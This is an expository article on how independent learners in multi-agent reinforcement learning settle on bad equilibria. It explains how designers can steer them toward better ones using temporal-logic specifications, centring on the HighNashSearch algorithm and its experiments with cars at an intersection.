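# Steering multi-agent learners toward good equilibria using formal task specifications

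## Why independent learners can settle on a bad equilibrium

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Because each agent's reward depends on what the others do, a group generally has no best achievable score to aim for, as an agent learning alone would. Instead, a group naturally settles at an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A game can have several equilibria, and one can be worse for every agent than another.

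Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium a group reaches *equilibrium selection*. It has become more important in practice as companies deploy learning software that interacts with other learning software, for instance in pricing and trading. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the risk in such settings is reaching a bad equilibrium rather than failing to reach one. They add that network effects and habits can then make escape difficult or impossible.

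Multi-agent systems often have a *designer*, meaning anyone who wants a good outcome and can hand out policies, change the rules or pay the agents. A designer might be a regulator, the owner of a trading platform or an engineer with a fleet of robots. The agents are *independent learners*, each improving its own behaviour for its own payoff, with no central training. The practical question is when a designer can reliably move such learners away from a bad equilibrium.

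### Markov games and Nash equilibrium

The standard model is the Markov game, which game theorists also call a stochastic game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes it as

$$G = (\mathcal N, \mathcal S, \{\mathcal A_i\}, \mathcal T, \{\mathcal R_i\}, \gamma, b_0).$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal S$ is the set of states, and $\mathcal A_i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$. The transition rule $\mathcal T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all agents' actions. Agent $i$ receives the reward $\mathcal R_i$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $b_0$ is the distribution of the starting state. All agents observe the state and act simultaneously. With one agent, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. If there is only one state, the agents repeatedly play a game given by a single payoff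 table, as in most of the examples below.

A *policy* $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action in each state. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) distinguishes the policy from the *learning algorithm*, the procedure that updates the policy from experience. This distinction matters for equilibrium selection because the equilibrium a group reaches depends on how its members learn, even though the game alone determines which sets of policies are equilibria.

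Agent $i$'s payoff under the joint policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted reward,

$$u_i(\pi) = \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathcal R_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except $i$. A joint policy $\pi^*$ is an *ε-Nash equilibrium* if, for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$,

$$u_i(\pi^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) - \varepsilon .$$

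In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. When ε is zero, this is a *Nash equilibrium*, and no agent can gain at all. In practice, the tolerance is needed when payoffs are estimated from simulation. For example, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, set ε to 0.05 and treat smaller gains as negligible next to their estimation error.

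*Social welfare* is a single score for how well all the agents do, usually the sum $W(\pi) = \sum_i u_i(\pi)$. The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not involve social welfare.

### The stag hunt

The stag hunt is the smallest game that shows how independent learners can settle on a bad equilibrium. Two hunters simultaneously choose Stag or Hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. The entries are the payoffs of the hunter who picks the row.

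| | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1 | 0 |
| Hare | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both hunters playing Stag is an equilibrium with welfare 2, because a hunter who switches to Hare drops from a payoff of 1 to 0.75. Both playing Hare is also an equilibrium, with welfare 1.5, because a hunter who switches to Stag drops from 0.75 to 0. Both hunters would prefer the first equilibrium, but neither can reach it from the second by switching alone.

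Now take a hunter whose partner plays Stag with probability $q$. Stag earns $q$ on average and Hare earns 0.75, so Stag pays only if $q$ is at least 0.75. Early in training a partner's policy is usually close to random. Against a partner who picks Stag half the time, Stag earns 0.5 and Hare earns 0.75, and any sensible learner shifts towards Hare. Its partner is going through the same process, so each now faces an even less promising stag hunter, and shifts further. Neither learner has made a mistake at any step. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which both play Stag with probability exactly 0.75. Its welfare is 1.5 as well, and the slightest push sends learners away from it.)

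Suppose both learners follow the gradient of their own payoff at equal speed, starting from Stag probabilities $p$ and $q$. The first learner's gradient is $q - 0.75$ and the second's is $p - 0.75$. The pair ends at Stag if $p + q > 1.5$ and at Hare if $p + q < 1.5$. One eighth of the square of possible starting points therefore leads to Stag, and the other seven eighths lead to Hare.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) plot such learning paths for their own stag hunt in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, and the overall pattern is the same. Learners from three of the four marked starting points end at the worst equilibrium, and only the pair that starts close to the good one reaches it. They chose those points for illustration, so three in four is not an estimate of how often learners end at the worst equilibrium.

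Independent learners can settle on a bad equilibrium even when their interests are identical. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two agents always receive the same reward and each has three actions. If both choose the first, second or third action, they each receive 10, 6 or 4, respectively. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they each receive −20, and every other mismatch gives 0. All three matches are equilibria. Against a partner who still explores at random, the first action averages −3.33, the second −4.67 and the third 1.33. Independent learners therefore drift to the third action and receive 4 instead of 10. The first action looks worse than the third during exploration because its reward depends far more on what the partner does.

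### Why good learning guarantees do not help

One might hope that a better learning algorithm would avoid the trap. The usual yardstick for a learner in a repeated game is *regret*, the gap between what it earned over $T$ rounds and what its best fixed action would have earned against the same opponents:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{a'_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_i(a'_i, a^t_{-i}) - u_i(a^t)\big].$$

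A *no-regret learner* is one whose average regret, $\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)/T$, goes to zero. Many standard algorithms have this property. Describing where groups of these learners end up requires a wider notion of equilibrium that allows the agents' actions to be correlated.

Imagine a designer who draws a joint action $a$ from a distribution $\sigma$ and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no agent gains from any rule $\phi_i$ that swaps recommended actions for others:

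$$\mathbb E_{a \sim \sigma}\big[u_i(\phi_i(a_i), a_{-i})\big] \le \mathbb E_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(a)\big] \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } \phi_i .$$

It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if the inequality holds at least for the constant rules, which replace every recommendation with the same action. An agent then has no reason to ignore the recommendations altogether, but it may have reason to disobey a particular one.

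In the stag hunt, a coin toss that sends both hunters after the stag or both after hares is a correlated equilibrium with welfare 1.75. Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition once agents have three actions. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two rock-paper-scissors players who always make the same random choice. Neither player would gain by switching to a fixed action, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player told to play rock knows that the other will also play rock and could win with paper, so it is not a correlated equilibrium.

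If every agent is a no-regret learner, the long-run frequencies of joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but this guarantee doesn't help select a good equilibrium from that set. In a stag hunt, two hunters who play Hare in every round have no regret, because each would have earned 0 by switching to Stag while the other played Hare. Regret measures only what a learner could have gained by changing its own actions, and reaching the better equilibrium requires both hunters to switch.

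Games with many states are harder still. If an agent had followed another policy, it would have visited other states and the other learners would have learned from different data, so the record of play does not show what that policy would have earned. In *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, D'Andrea and Light (2026) conclude that one should not generally expect standard decentralised algorithms to reach the usual stationary equilibria of Markov games, which are also hard to compute. They prove that two common kinds of algorithm converge to a weaker equilibrium, defined as a distribution over states and joint policies. Under this distribution, no agent that has seen the state but not its recommended action can gain by choosing some fixed action at that step, given that everyone follows the drawn policies afterwards. In a game with one state, this is ordinary coarse correlated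 equilibrium, so always hunting hares also qualifies.

### Noise favours the safe equilibrium

So far, the starting point alone has determined which equilibrium the learners reach. Real learners also deviate from the action that looks best, often deliberately, because they need to explore. Enough stag hunting of this kind could move a pair out of the Hare equilibrium, but deviations move pairs from Stag to Hare more easily.

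The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten call an equilibrium *payoff-dominant* if it gives every player more than the alternative, as Stag does. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to an opponent who picks at random. Against such an opponent Hare earns 0.75 and Stag 0.5, so Hare is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten's general test takes what each player would lose by being the only one to switch away from an equilibrium and multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product is $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$ for Stag and $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$ for Hare, nine times as much. If the hare were worth less than 0.5, Stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

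Two papers from 1993 connected this static comparison to learning. In one, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied a finite population that plays such a game repeatedly. In each period, players move towards whichever action does better against the current mix, but each player also has a small chance of switching at random, which counts as an error. Without errors, a population that is all Stag or all Hare would never change. Errors occasionally move the population from one action to the other, and the likelihood of each shift depends on how many players must err at once. Among 100 stag hunters, about 25 must err before Hare becomes the better choice for the rest, while among 100 hare hunters, about 75 must err before Stag does. If each error has probability ε, the first shift has a likelihood of the order of $\varepsilon^{25}$ and the second of $\varepsilon^{75}$. As ε shrinks,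 the population therefore comes to spend practically all its time at Hare.

H. Peyton Young reached the same conclusion for two-by-two coordination games with a different kind of player, who best-responds to a random sample of past play and occasionally makes mistakes. His method of counting mistakes also applies to larger games, but the selected equilibrium may not be risk-dominant in those games.

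Garrido-Merchán (2026) restates the point for independent learning by computing the long-run behaviour of *log-linear learning*. In this process, one agent at a time reconsiders and picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the action's payoff against the partner's current choice. A high β means few mistakes. His stag hunt is milder than the one above. Joint Stag gives 4, Hare gives 3, and a lone stag hunter gets 1. The shares of time are as follows.

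| β | Both play Stag | Both play Hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.427 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.853 |
| 10 | 0.0000454 | 0.99995 |

As the agents become more accurate, they spend less time at the equilibrium that is better for both. In the running example, they spend $e^{\beta/2}$ times as long at Hare as at Stag, which is about 148 times as long at β = 10. Garrido-Merchán concludes that more samples, a larger network or a better learning rate will not correct this, because the optimisation has not failed.

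These results apply to learners who never stop making mistakes, and only over the very long run. A large population that reaches Stag may stay there longer than anyone will observe it, and if exploration fades during training, learners may keep whatever behavior they have reached by then. In these cases, the starting point predicts the outcome better than the long-run results do. In the stag hunt, however, most starting points also lead to Hare.

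### Tasks as formulas, payoffs as probabilities

The hunters came with a table of numbers. A designer of robots or software more often starts from a description of what each agent has to get done, and a *specification* makes that description exact: it is a formula that says which courses of play count as success. Take the task "reach A, then B, never enter C", where A, B and C are separate regions of a map. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things unfold over time, it reads

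$$\varphi = \mathsf F(A \wedge \mathsf F B) \wedge \mathsf G\, \neg C .$$

$\mathsf F$ stands for "at some point from now on", $\mathsf G$ for "at every point from now on", $\wedge$ for "and", and $\neg$ for "not". The first half requires the agent to be in A at some point and to get to B later. The second half rules out C for the whole episode. The agent may visit B before A, but it must return to B after visiting A.

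A small automaton can check this formula while the agent moves. It has four states:

- *Start*: the agent has not yet reached A. Entering A leads to *Halfway*.
- *Halfway*: the agent has reached A but not B since. Entering B leads to *Done*.
- *Done*: the agent has reached A and then B. The automaton stays here as long as the agent keeps out of C.
- *Failed*: the agent has entered C. This state is reachable from each of the other three, and there is no way out of it.

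The episode succeeds if it ends with the automaton in *Done*. Adalat and colleagues build a similar automaton for a pursuit game in which an intruder has to breach a guarded goal and never collide with anyone. Software translates the formula into an automaton. In the worst case, translation time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but for simple tasks like these it is a matter of milliseconds.

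Adding rewards to the automaton gives a *reward machine*. In the simplest version, the agent receives 1 at the end if the automaton is then in *Done*, and 0 otherwise. The reward comes at the end because an agent that collected it on first entering *Done* could then drive into C without losing it. The agent's policy has to depend on the automaton's state as well as the agent's position on the map, since the right move from a given spot depends on whether the agent has already visited A. With several agents, each has its own automaton, and the automata all run in parallel. Adalat and colleagues prove that combining the original game with these automata and a clock gives another Markov game with the same payoffs.

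Those payoffs have a simple meaning. Let $R_\varphi(\tau)$ be the final reward on a course of play $\tau$. It is 1 if $\tau$ satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so its average under a joint policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb E_\pi[R_\varphi] = \sum_\tau \Pr{}_\pi(\tau)\, \mathbf 1[\tau \text{ satisfies } \varphi] = \Pr{}_\pi(\varphi).$$

Expected reward equals the *satisfaction probability*, the chance that play meets the specification, so an agent raises this probability by learning to earn more reward.

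The stag hunt can now arise from specifications alone. Suppose two robots each have the task above, and a gate in front of B takes two robots to lift. Each robot can go to the gate or take a detour alone, and on the detour it slips into C one time in four. If both go to the gate, both always succeed. A robot that waits there alone never succeeds, and one that takes the detour succeeds with probability 0.75 whatever the other does. These are the stag hunt's payoffs of 1, 0 and 0.75. Neither robot's formula mentions the other robot, but the formulas and the map together still create the bad equilibrium in which both take the detour.

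The equality between reward and probability holds for undiscounted rewards, but many training set-ups multiply a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$. Adalat and colleagues show that if all episodes have the same length, this discounting only rescales the payoffs and leaves the exact Nash equilibria unchanged. But if an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, discounting favours quick success over likely success.

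Say the gate route takes 50 steps, the detour takes 10, and γ is 0.99. Joint success at the gate is then worth $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ to each robot, and the detour is worth $0.75 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.68$. Discounting has removed the good equilibrium from the game the robots are learning, although it remains in the game the designer intended. Setting γ to 1, which is harmless when episodes are finite, or close enough to 1 fixes this. For episodes of at most 100 steps, the distortion is below 0.05 if γ is at least about 0.9995, according to Adalat and colleagues' bound.

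### Four kinds of intervention

A designer who sees learners heading for the detour can respond in four ways. The first is to use the agents' specifications to search for policies that form an equilibrium with high welfare, then give each agent its policy. The second is to change the rules of the game so that its equilibria meet a requirement written in logic. The third is to pay the learners to move to a chosen equilibrium, as Zhang and colleagues do with payments whose average per round goes to zero. The fourth is to build learners that find good equilibria by themselves, for instance by giving them optimistic initial estimates of each action's value.

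## Searching for a good equilibrium from the agents' specifications

The designer's most direct answer to a bad equilibrium is to work out a better one and hand each agent its part. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, built an algorithm for this, HighNashSearch. The designer supplies one specification per agent, and the algorithm looks for a joint policy π that solves

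$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi \text{ being an } \varepsilon\text{-Nash equilibrium}.$$

Here $J_i(\pi)$ is the probability that play under π satisfies agent $i$'s specification. Welfare is the average of these probabilities, so a plan that guarantees success for two of four agents and failure for the other two has welfare 0.5. The designer does not know the game's transition probabilities and has to learn them from a simulator.

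Most earlier methods for learning equilibria in Markov games returned any equilibrium they could find. With HighNashSearch, the designer computes the policies centrally before the agents act, so the agents' starting points and exploration no longer determine the outcome. The equilibrium condition matters afterwards, when an agent's owner might replace its policy.

### Why formulas instead of rewards

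Jothimurugan and colleagues give two reasons for starting from specifications. First, a reward function describes a task at a low level, by attaching numbers to individual states and actions, and is hard to get right by hand. If a robot should visit A and then B, and the designer rewards it each time it enters A, it may earn more by driving in and out of A than by going on to B. Second, a reward function leaves out the stages of a task, and a learner given the stages can practise them separately. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a later tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), adds that hand-written rewards may fail to capture complex objectives at all.

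Specifications also help when the aim is high welfare, because each agent's payoff is a probability, so all payoffs are on the same scale from 0 to 1. With hand-written rewards, an agent whose designer happened to use larger numbers would count for more in the average. Using a common scale is still a judgement that success at every task is equally valuable.

Ambadkar (2026), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis summary that shares the tutorial's title, argues that coarse or under-specified formulas often limit the method in practice. For example, a formula that only requires a robot to reach B gives no intermediate stages to practise. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, by Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), presents AutoSpec, a tool that adds detail to such formulas automatically. Any course of play that satisfies the refined formula also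 satisfies the original, but the reverse need not hold. In a game, a stricter formula can therefore lower some payoffs, so an equilibrium for the refined formulas may not be one for the originals.

### From formulas to candidate plans

HighNashSearch takes specifications in SPECTRL, a small language with four constructions:

- *achieve b*: play reaches a state in which condition *b* holds.
- *φ ensuring b*: play satisfies φ, and *b* holds all the way through.
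- *φ₁; φ₂*: play satisfies φ₁ and then φ₂.
- *φ₁ or φ₂*: play satisfies at least one of the two.

The robots' task from the gate example, "reach A, then B, never enter C", becomes *(achieve in-A; achieve in-B) ensuring outside-C*.

The algorithm turns each formula into an *abstract graph*. A vertex is a region that the agent has to reach, and an edge represents the stretches of play that lead from one region to the next without breaking a safety condition. The robot's graph is a chain from the start to A and then to B, and the robot must stay outside C along both edges. An *or* in the formula would split the chain into branches. The graph has no cycles, and its number of vertices grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

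These graphs make the search feasible. The number of deterministic joint policies is at least of the order of $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|^{H-1}}$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of joint actions, $|\mathcal S|$ the number of states and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. With four joint actions, ten states and three steps, this is about $10^{60}$. HighNashSearch instead considers one policy for each way of working through the formulas, and the number of these policies does not depend on the number of states or steps.

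Agents' goals may conflict, so the algorithm goes through every set of agents that might succeed together. For each set, it combines the members' abstract graphs into a *product graph*. Each vertex records how far each member has got. On each edge, at least one member advances in its own graph while the rest stay where they are. Every member must remain safe throughout, including one that reaches its region early and has to wait for the others. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that any course of play that follows a path to a final vertex satisfies the specification of every agent in the set, though agents outside the set may fail.

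For two robots, each with a chain of three vertices, the product graph has 9 vertices and 16 edges. It has 13 paths from start to finish, because the robots can advance one at a time or together. Including the graphs for the two single-robot sets brings the totals to 20 edges and 15 paths.

HighNashSearch learns one joint policy for each edge. It treats all the agents as a single cooperative controller and trains that controller with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. The controller earns a reward of 1 if the agents achieve the edge. The algorithm trains the edges in order from the start of the graph, so the states from which each later edge begins are already known. Where several edges lead into a vertex, it averages the states in which they end.

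Joining the edge policies along a path gives a complete plan. The agents run the first edge's policy until they have achieved that edge, then switch to the next. The algorithm simulates every plan, estimates each agent's success probability and ranks the plans by welfare. In the gate example, a plan that takes both robots from A to B together can use the gate, so both always succeed. Its welfare is 1, so it ranks first.

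### Checking a plan for profitable deviations

Cooperative training ignores incentives, so a high-ranking plan may require an agent to sacrifice its own task. HighNashSearch takes the plans in order of welfare and checks whether the threat of punishment could deter agents from deviating from each one. Every agent $i$ receives a *punishment strategy* for each other agent $j$. If $j$ is the first to deviate from the plan, the others switch to their punishment strategies against $j$ for the rest of the episode. Plans are deterministic, so the agents can recognise a deviation from a single wrong action.

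The harshest possible punishment reduces agent $j$'s best achievable score to

$$\mathrm{dev}_j = \min_{\tau_j}\ \max_{\pi'_j}\ J_j(\pi'_j,\ \text{others follow the plan, then } \tau_j),$$

where $\tau_j$ is the set of strategies that the others use against $j$. This is the value of a two-player zero-sum game, a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The deviator is one player and tries to satisfy its specification. All the other agents together form its opponent and try only to stop it. In this game, the state also records the current stage of the plan, the deviator's progress on its reward machine, and whether it has deviated yet. Until it does, the game ignores the opponent's choices and uses the actions in the plan.

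To solve these games, the algorithm first builds a model of the environment. Starting from the initial state, it tries every joint action many times, records how often each state follows, and repeats this from each new state it finds. It needs to build the model only once, because it can use the same model for every plan and every possible deviator. It then computes each game's value by working backwards from the end of the episode.

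Write $\widehat{\mathrm{dev}}_j$ for the estimated value and δ for the largest error it may have. A plan passes if, for every agent $j$,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{dev}}_j \le J_j(\pi) + \varepsilon - \delta .$$

Subtracting δ allows for the estimate being too low. In the experiments, ε was 0.06 and δ was 0.01, so an agent's estimated score from deviating could exceed its score under the plan by at most 0.05. The search returns the first plan that passes, together with its punishment strategies.

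The *soundness guarantee* is that, with probability at least $1-p$, any policy the algorithm returns is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The designer chooses the failure probability $p$, and a smaller $p$ requires more samples. Jothimurugan and colleagues also prove that if any punishments can turn a plan into an ε-Nash equilibrium, the harshest ones can, so the algorithm only needs to check those. However, the algorithm is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. If every plan on its list fails the check, it reports that it has found none, even though one may exist outside the list.

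The gate plan passes the check without needing any threats, because each robot already succeeds with probability 1 and cannot do better. The same holds for any plan under which every agent is certain to succeed, so the check matters only when goals conflict or success is uncertain.

### Four cars at an intersection

Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate such a conflict with four cars. The blue, green and orange cars travel from east to west, with blue in front, and the black car travels from north to south. At each step a car can move forward or stay put. No car may crash, and each has a goal of its own:

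- *Black*: cross before green and orange.
- *Blue*: cross before black, and stay a car length ahead of green and orange.
- *Green*: cross before black.
- *Orange*: cross before black.

The black car's goal is incompatible with the green and orange cars' goals, so at most three cars can succeed. In the best cooperative plan, the black car waits while the other three cross, giving a welfare of 0.75.

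HighNashSearch rejects this plan. Blue has to stay a car length ahead, which leaves a gap behind it, and the black car can drive into the gap and cross before green and orange. The algorithm trains the black car to deviate and the other three to stop it, but they fail. Black's score under the plan is close to 0, so it gains far more than the tolerance by deviating.

The algorithm eventually accepts a plan in which blue crosses first, black second, and green and orange last. Blue and black succeed, so welfare is 0.5. Green and orange fail, but neither can gain more than ε by leaving the plan. Requiring a stable plan therefore means that one fewer of the four cars succeeds.

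### How it compared with other methods

The experiments covered five sets of specifications at the intersection, with three to five cars. A car that tries to move succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise stays where it is. Jothimurugan and colleagues ran each method ten times per set, with a limit of 24 hours per run and roughly equal numbers of samples.

One baseline was Nash value iteration (NVI). It estimates the transition probabilities, then works backwards from the last step, picking the equilibrium with the highest welfare for the choice the agents face at each state and step. The other baseline, MAQRM, adapts a method for cooperative teams from *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020). That method splits a team's task into individual tasks and trains the agents in parallel. At the intersection each car already has its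 own task, so MAQRM uses only the parallel training, in which each car runs Q-learning on the reward from its own reward machine. Of the three methods, MAQRM is the closest to a group of independent learners, although each car also sees the others' progress on their tasks.

The table gives average welfare, followed in brackets by the largest gain any one car could make by deviating. A gain near 0 indicates an equilibrium.

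| Specifications | HighNashSearch | NVI | MAQRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars against one | 0.33 (0.00) | 0.32 (0.00) | 0.18 (0.51) |
| Four cars, blue need not keep its distance | 0.55 (0.01) | 0.04 (0.02) | 0.12 (0.20) |
| Four cars, as described above | 0.49 (0.00) | 0.45 (0.00) | 0.11 (0.22) |
| Three cars with compatible goals | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.98 (0.00) | 0.23 (0.39) |
| Two cars against three | 0.58 (0.00) | 0.05 (0.01) | no result |

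HighNashSearch finished all 50 of its runs. On the three cars with compatible goals, NVI scored higher than HighNashSearch, 0.98 against 0.90, but its average covers only the 4 of 10 runs it finished. With five cars, NVI finished 7 of 10 runs and MAQRM finished none. MAQRM finished all of its other runs.

MAQRM's cars did not reach an equilibrium. In the first set, at least one car could have raised its chance of success by about 51 percentage points. NVI did find equilibria, but some had low welfare. In two of the five sets, almost no car reached its goal under the equilibrium NVI chose. NVI picks the best equilibrium at each step, which does not necessarily lead to the best one overall.

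Jothimurugan and colleagues report that NVI does about as well as HighNashSearch when all agents can succeed together. Their additional experiments only partly support this. In one, three agents move along a single lane and must reach certain points in a given order. HighNashSearch reached a welfare of 1.00 on both of the two hardest orderings, while NVI reached 0.33 and 0.00. In another, two agents visit locations on a four-by-four grid without colliding. NVI matched or slightly beat HighNashSearch on the four shorter tasks, but on the longest it scored 0.13 and HighNashSearch scored 0.86.

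These experiments do not fully test the soundness guarantee. At δ = 0.01, the proof requires more than 20,000 samples for each state and joint action even in the smallest conceivable game, but the experiments used 1,000. The evidence that the policies are equilibria comes instead from a separate test, which used Q-learning to search for a better policy for each agent while the others kept theirs. Q-learning can miss a profitable deviation, so the true gains may be larger than those reported. But the reported gains are so close to zero in all the games that large undetected gains seem unlikely in environments this small.

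### What the search can miss

HighNashSearch is not guaranteed to find the best equilibrium, or even one close to it. It examines only the plans that its edge policies can form. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a better equilibrium that their search missed.

It arises in the second set of specifications, where blue no longer has to keep a car length ahead. Blue can then drive into the middle of the intersection and wait there until green and orange have caught up. With no gap between them, all three cross before black can get in. Three cars succeed, black cannot improve its outcome by deviating, and welfare is 0.75. The search instead settled on plans in which two cars succeed. (Its average of 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.10, is what eight runs at 0.5 and two at 0.75 would produce, so it may occasionally have found a three-car plan by luck.)

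During cooperative training, the black car does whatever helps the other three, so blue gains nothing by blocking it. The punishment strategies cannot supply the block either, because they start only after a deviation, when the black car is already in the gap. The search can therefore miss an equilibrium that depends on making a deviation impossible in advance, even if the check would have accepted it.

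Jothimurugan and colleagues expect that better components could overcome this. For instance, one could take a plan that fails the check, retrain it against the deviation that broke it, and check it again. This might find blue's waiting move, but it still would not guarantee the highest welfare. The difficulty is partly inherent, because deciding whether a suitable equilibrium exists is NP-complete even for simple reachability goals in deterministic games.

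### The cost of more agents

The number of edge policies is at most of the order of $(|\varphi|^2+1)^n$, where $|\varphi|$ is the length of the longest specification and $n$ is the number of agents. For robots with the three-vertex chain above, the exact number is $6^n - 4^n$, which gives 20 policies for two robots, 6,752 for five and about 59 million for ten. Each policy needs its own training run. The number of candidate plans grows even faster, from 15 for two robots to 451 for three.

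The check's running time is polynomial in the number of states and joint actions, but both grow exponentially with the number of agents. Each extra car doubles the number of joint actions and multiplies the number of states by the number of positions the car can occupy. In the intersection experiments, HighNashSearch used about 2 million simulation steps for three cars, 12.6 million for four and 62 million for five.

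Stopping at the first plan that passes saves time when a good equilibrium is near the top of the list. Jothimurugan and colleagues also suggest using domain knowledge to shorten the list. A traffic engineer, for example, could drop plans in which cars from the two roads alternate. Even with both measures, the number of edge policies still grows exponentially.

### What the designer and the agents must see

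To build its model, HighNashSearch has to draw samples from any state it has visited. A software simulator can usually return to a saved state, but a designer experimenting with real cars or a live market cannot keep restoring an earlier one. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that other algorithms can solve the punishment games without this ability and need only somewhat more data. Even those algorithms have to control all the agents during training, which a designer may not be able to do when the agents have different owners.

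The agents must also observe each other's actions as well as the results, because a punishment begins when an agent takes an action other than the one in the plan. At the intersection, a car that should have moved but is still in the same place may have disobeyed, or it may have tried to move and failed, which happens 5% of the time. The other cars couldn't tell which from positions alone. If they punished every failure to move, they would often punish an obedient car, and if they ignored such failures, a car could delay without being punished.

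Threats of this kind also make HighNashSearch less suitable for agents that are still exploring than for agents that receive finished policies. Suppose four agents each try a random action 1% of the time, and every such action differs from the plan. The chance that none of them deviates in a ten-step episode is $0.99^{40}$, about 67%. In the remaining third of episodes, the agents abandon a good plan to punish a random action. They could explore less or ignore a first deviation, but the guarantee would then no longer hold as proved.

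### Would the punishers really punish?

Every plan that relies on threats depends on the other agents being willing to carry them out. The punishments HighNashSearch computes minimise the deviator's score and ignore the punishers' own scores. Nash equilibrium allows this because no agent deviates in equilibrium, so no agent ever has to lower its own score to punish another.

Suppose robot 1 leaves the agreed route and robot 2's punishment strategy is to park across a corridor. Robot 1 can no longer finish its task, but neither can robot 2, which would have had a 75% chance if it had carried on. Robot 1 will not be deterred by this threat if it expects robot 2 to pursue its own goal. Game theorists rule out such threats by requiring a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the policies form an equilibrium from every point play could reach, including points after a deviation. HighNashSearch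 does not impose this requirement.

NVI's policies do satisfy it, apart from estimation error, because NVI chooses an equilibrium at every state and step. The comparison is therefore not entirely like for like. Where goals conflict, HighNashSearch may have reached higher welfare partly by using threats that NVI could not. Such threats cannot explain the difference in the single-lane tasks where HighNashSearch scored 1.00, because a plan in which everyone succeeds doesn't need them.

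The equilibrium check is useful because an agent's owner might replace its policy. An owner who can do that can also remove a punishment that hurts the agent carrying it out, so the designer cannot assume that agents will execute whatever punishment strategies they were programmed with. If the designer could bind the agents to their programs, it could also bind the four cars to the plan with welfare 0.75, and there would be no need for an equilibrium.

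In a plausible middle case, an owner looks for changes that improve everyday performance but never examines the punishment strategies, which almost never run. The strategies would then remain in the program, and the threat would work as long as other owners expected them to remain. How long this lasts depends on how closely owners inspect their agents' policies.

The agents could also use a milder threat, responding to a deviation by switching to an ordinary equilibrium that is bad for the deviator, such as one computed by NVI. Each agent would then be playing its best response, so carrying out the threat would be in its own interest. However, the designer would lose some plans that only harsher threats can support. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that in infinitely repeated games, under fairly mild conditions, sufficiently patient players can support harsh punishments by rewarding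 the punishers afterwards. But HighNashSearch works with episodes of fixed length, so a deviation near the end leaves no time for such rewards.

### Later work is mostly cooperative

Much of the multi-agent research on specifications since then has set incentives aside and studied how a team can carry out unfamiliar instructions. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik et al., 2026) provides 19 environments for testing this. In the multi-agent part, a team receives one specification for the whole system and has to divide the work. The tested methods had learned from single-agent tasks, and a central coordinator tracked the team's progress.

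The best method, GenZ-LTL, succeeded in 80% of episodes when the agents had separate goals and 69% when they had to cooperate, for instance by visiting the same region together. It had succeeded in 96% to 98% on single-agent tasks in the same environment, where robots move among coloured zones. The multi-agent tests did not count collisions, which made them easier than the intersection in that respect. Some specifications were beyond all the methods, such as those that require one agent to wait until another has completed part of its task. The agents had no way to learn how much of their tasks the others had completed.

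*SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık et al., 2026) tackles this coordination problem with a central planner. The specifications combine each agent's own task with requirements on the team, for example that one robot inspect an area before another enters, or that at least two robots be in a region at the same time. The planner divides these specifications into small subtasks, each with something to reach and something to avoid. It then builds a joint schedule by sampling combinations of subtasks that do not conflict. Each agent carries out its part with a policy it learned in advance and can reuse for new specifications.

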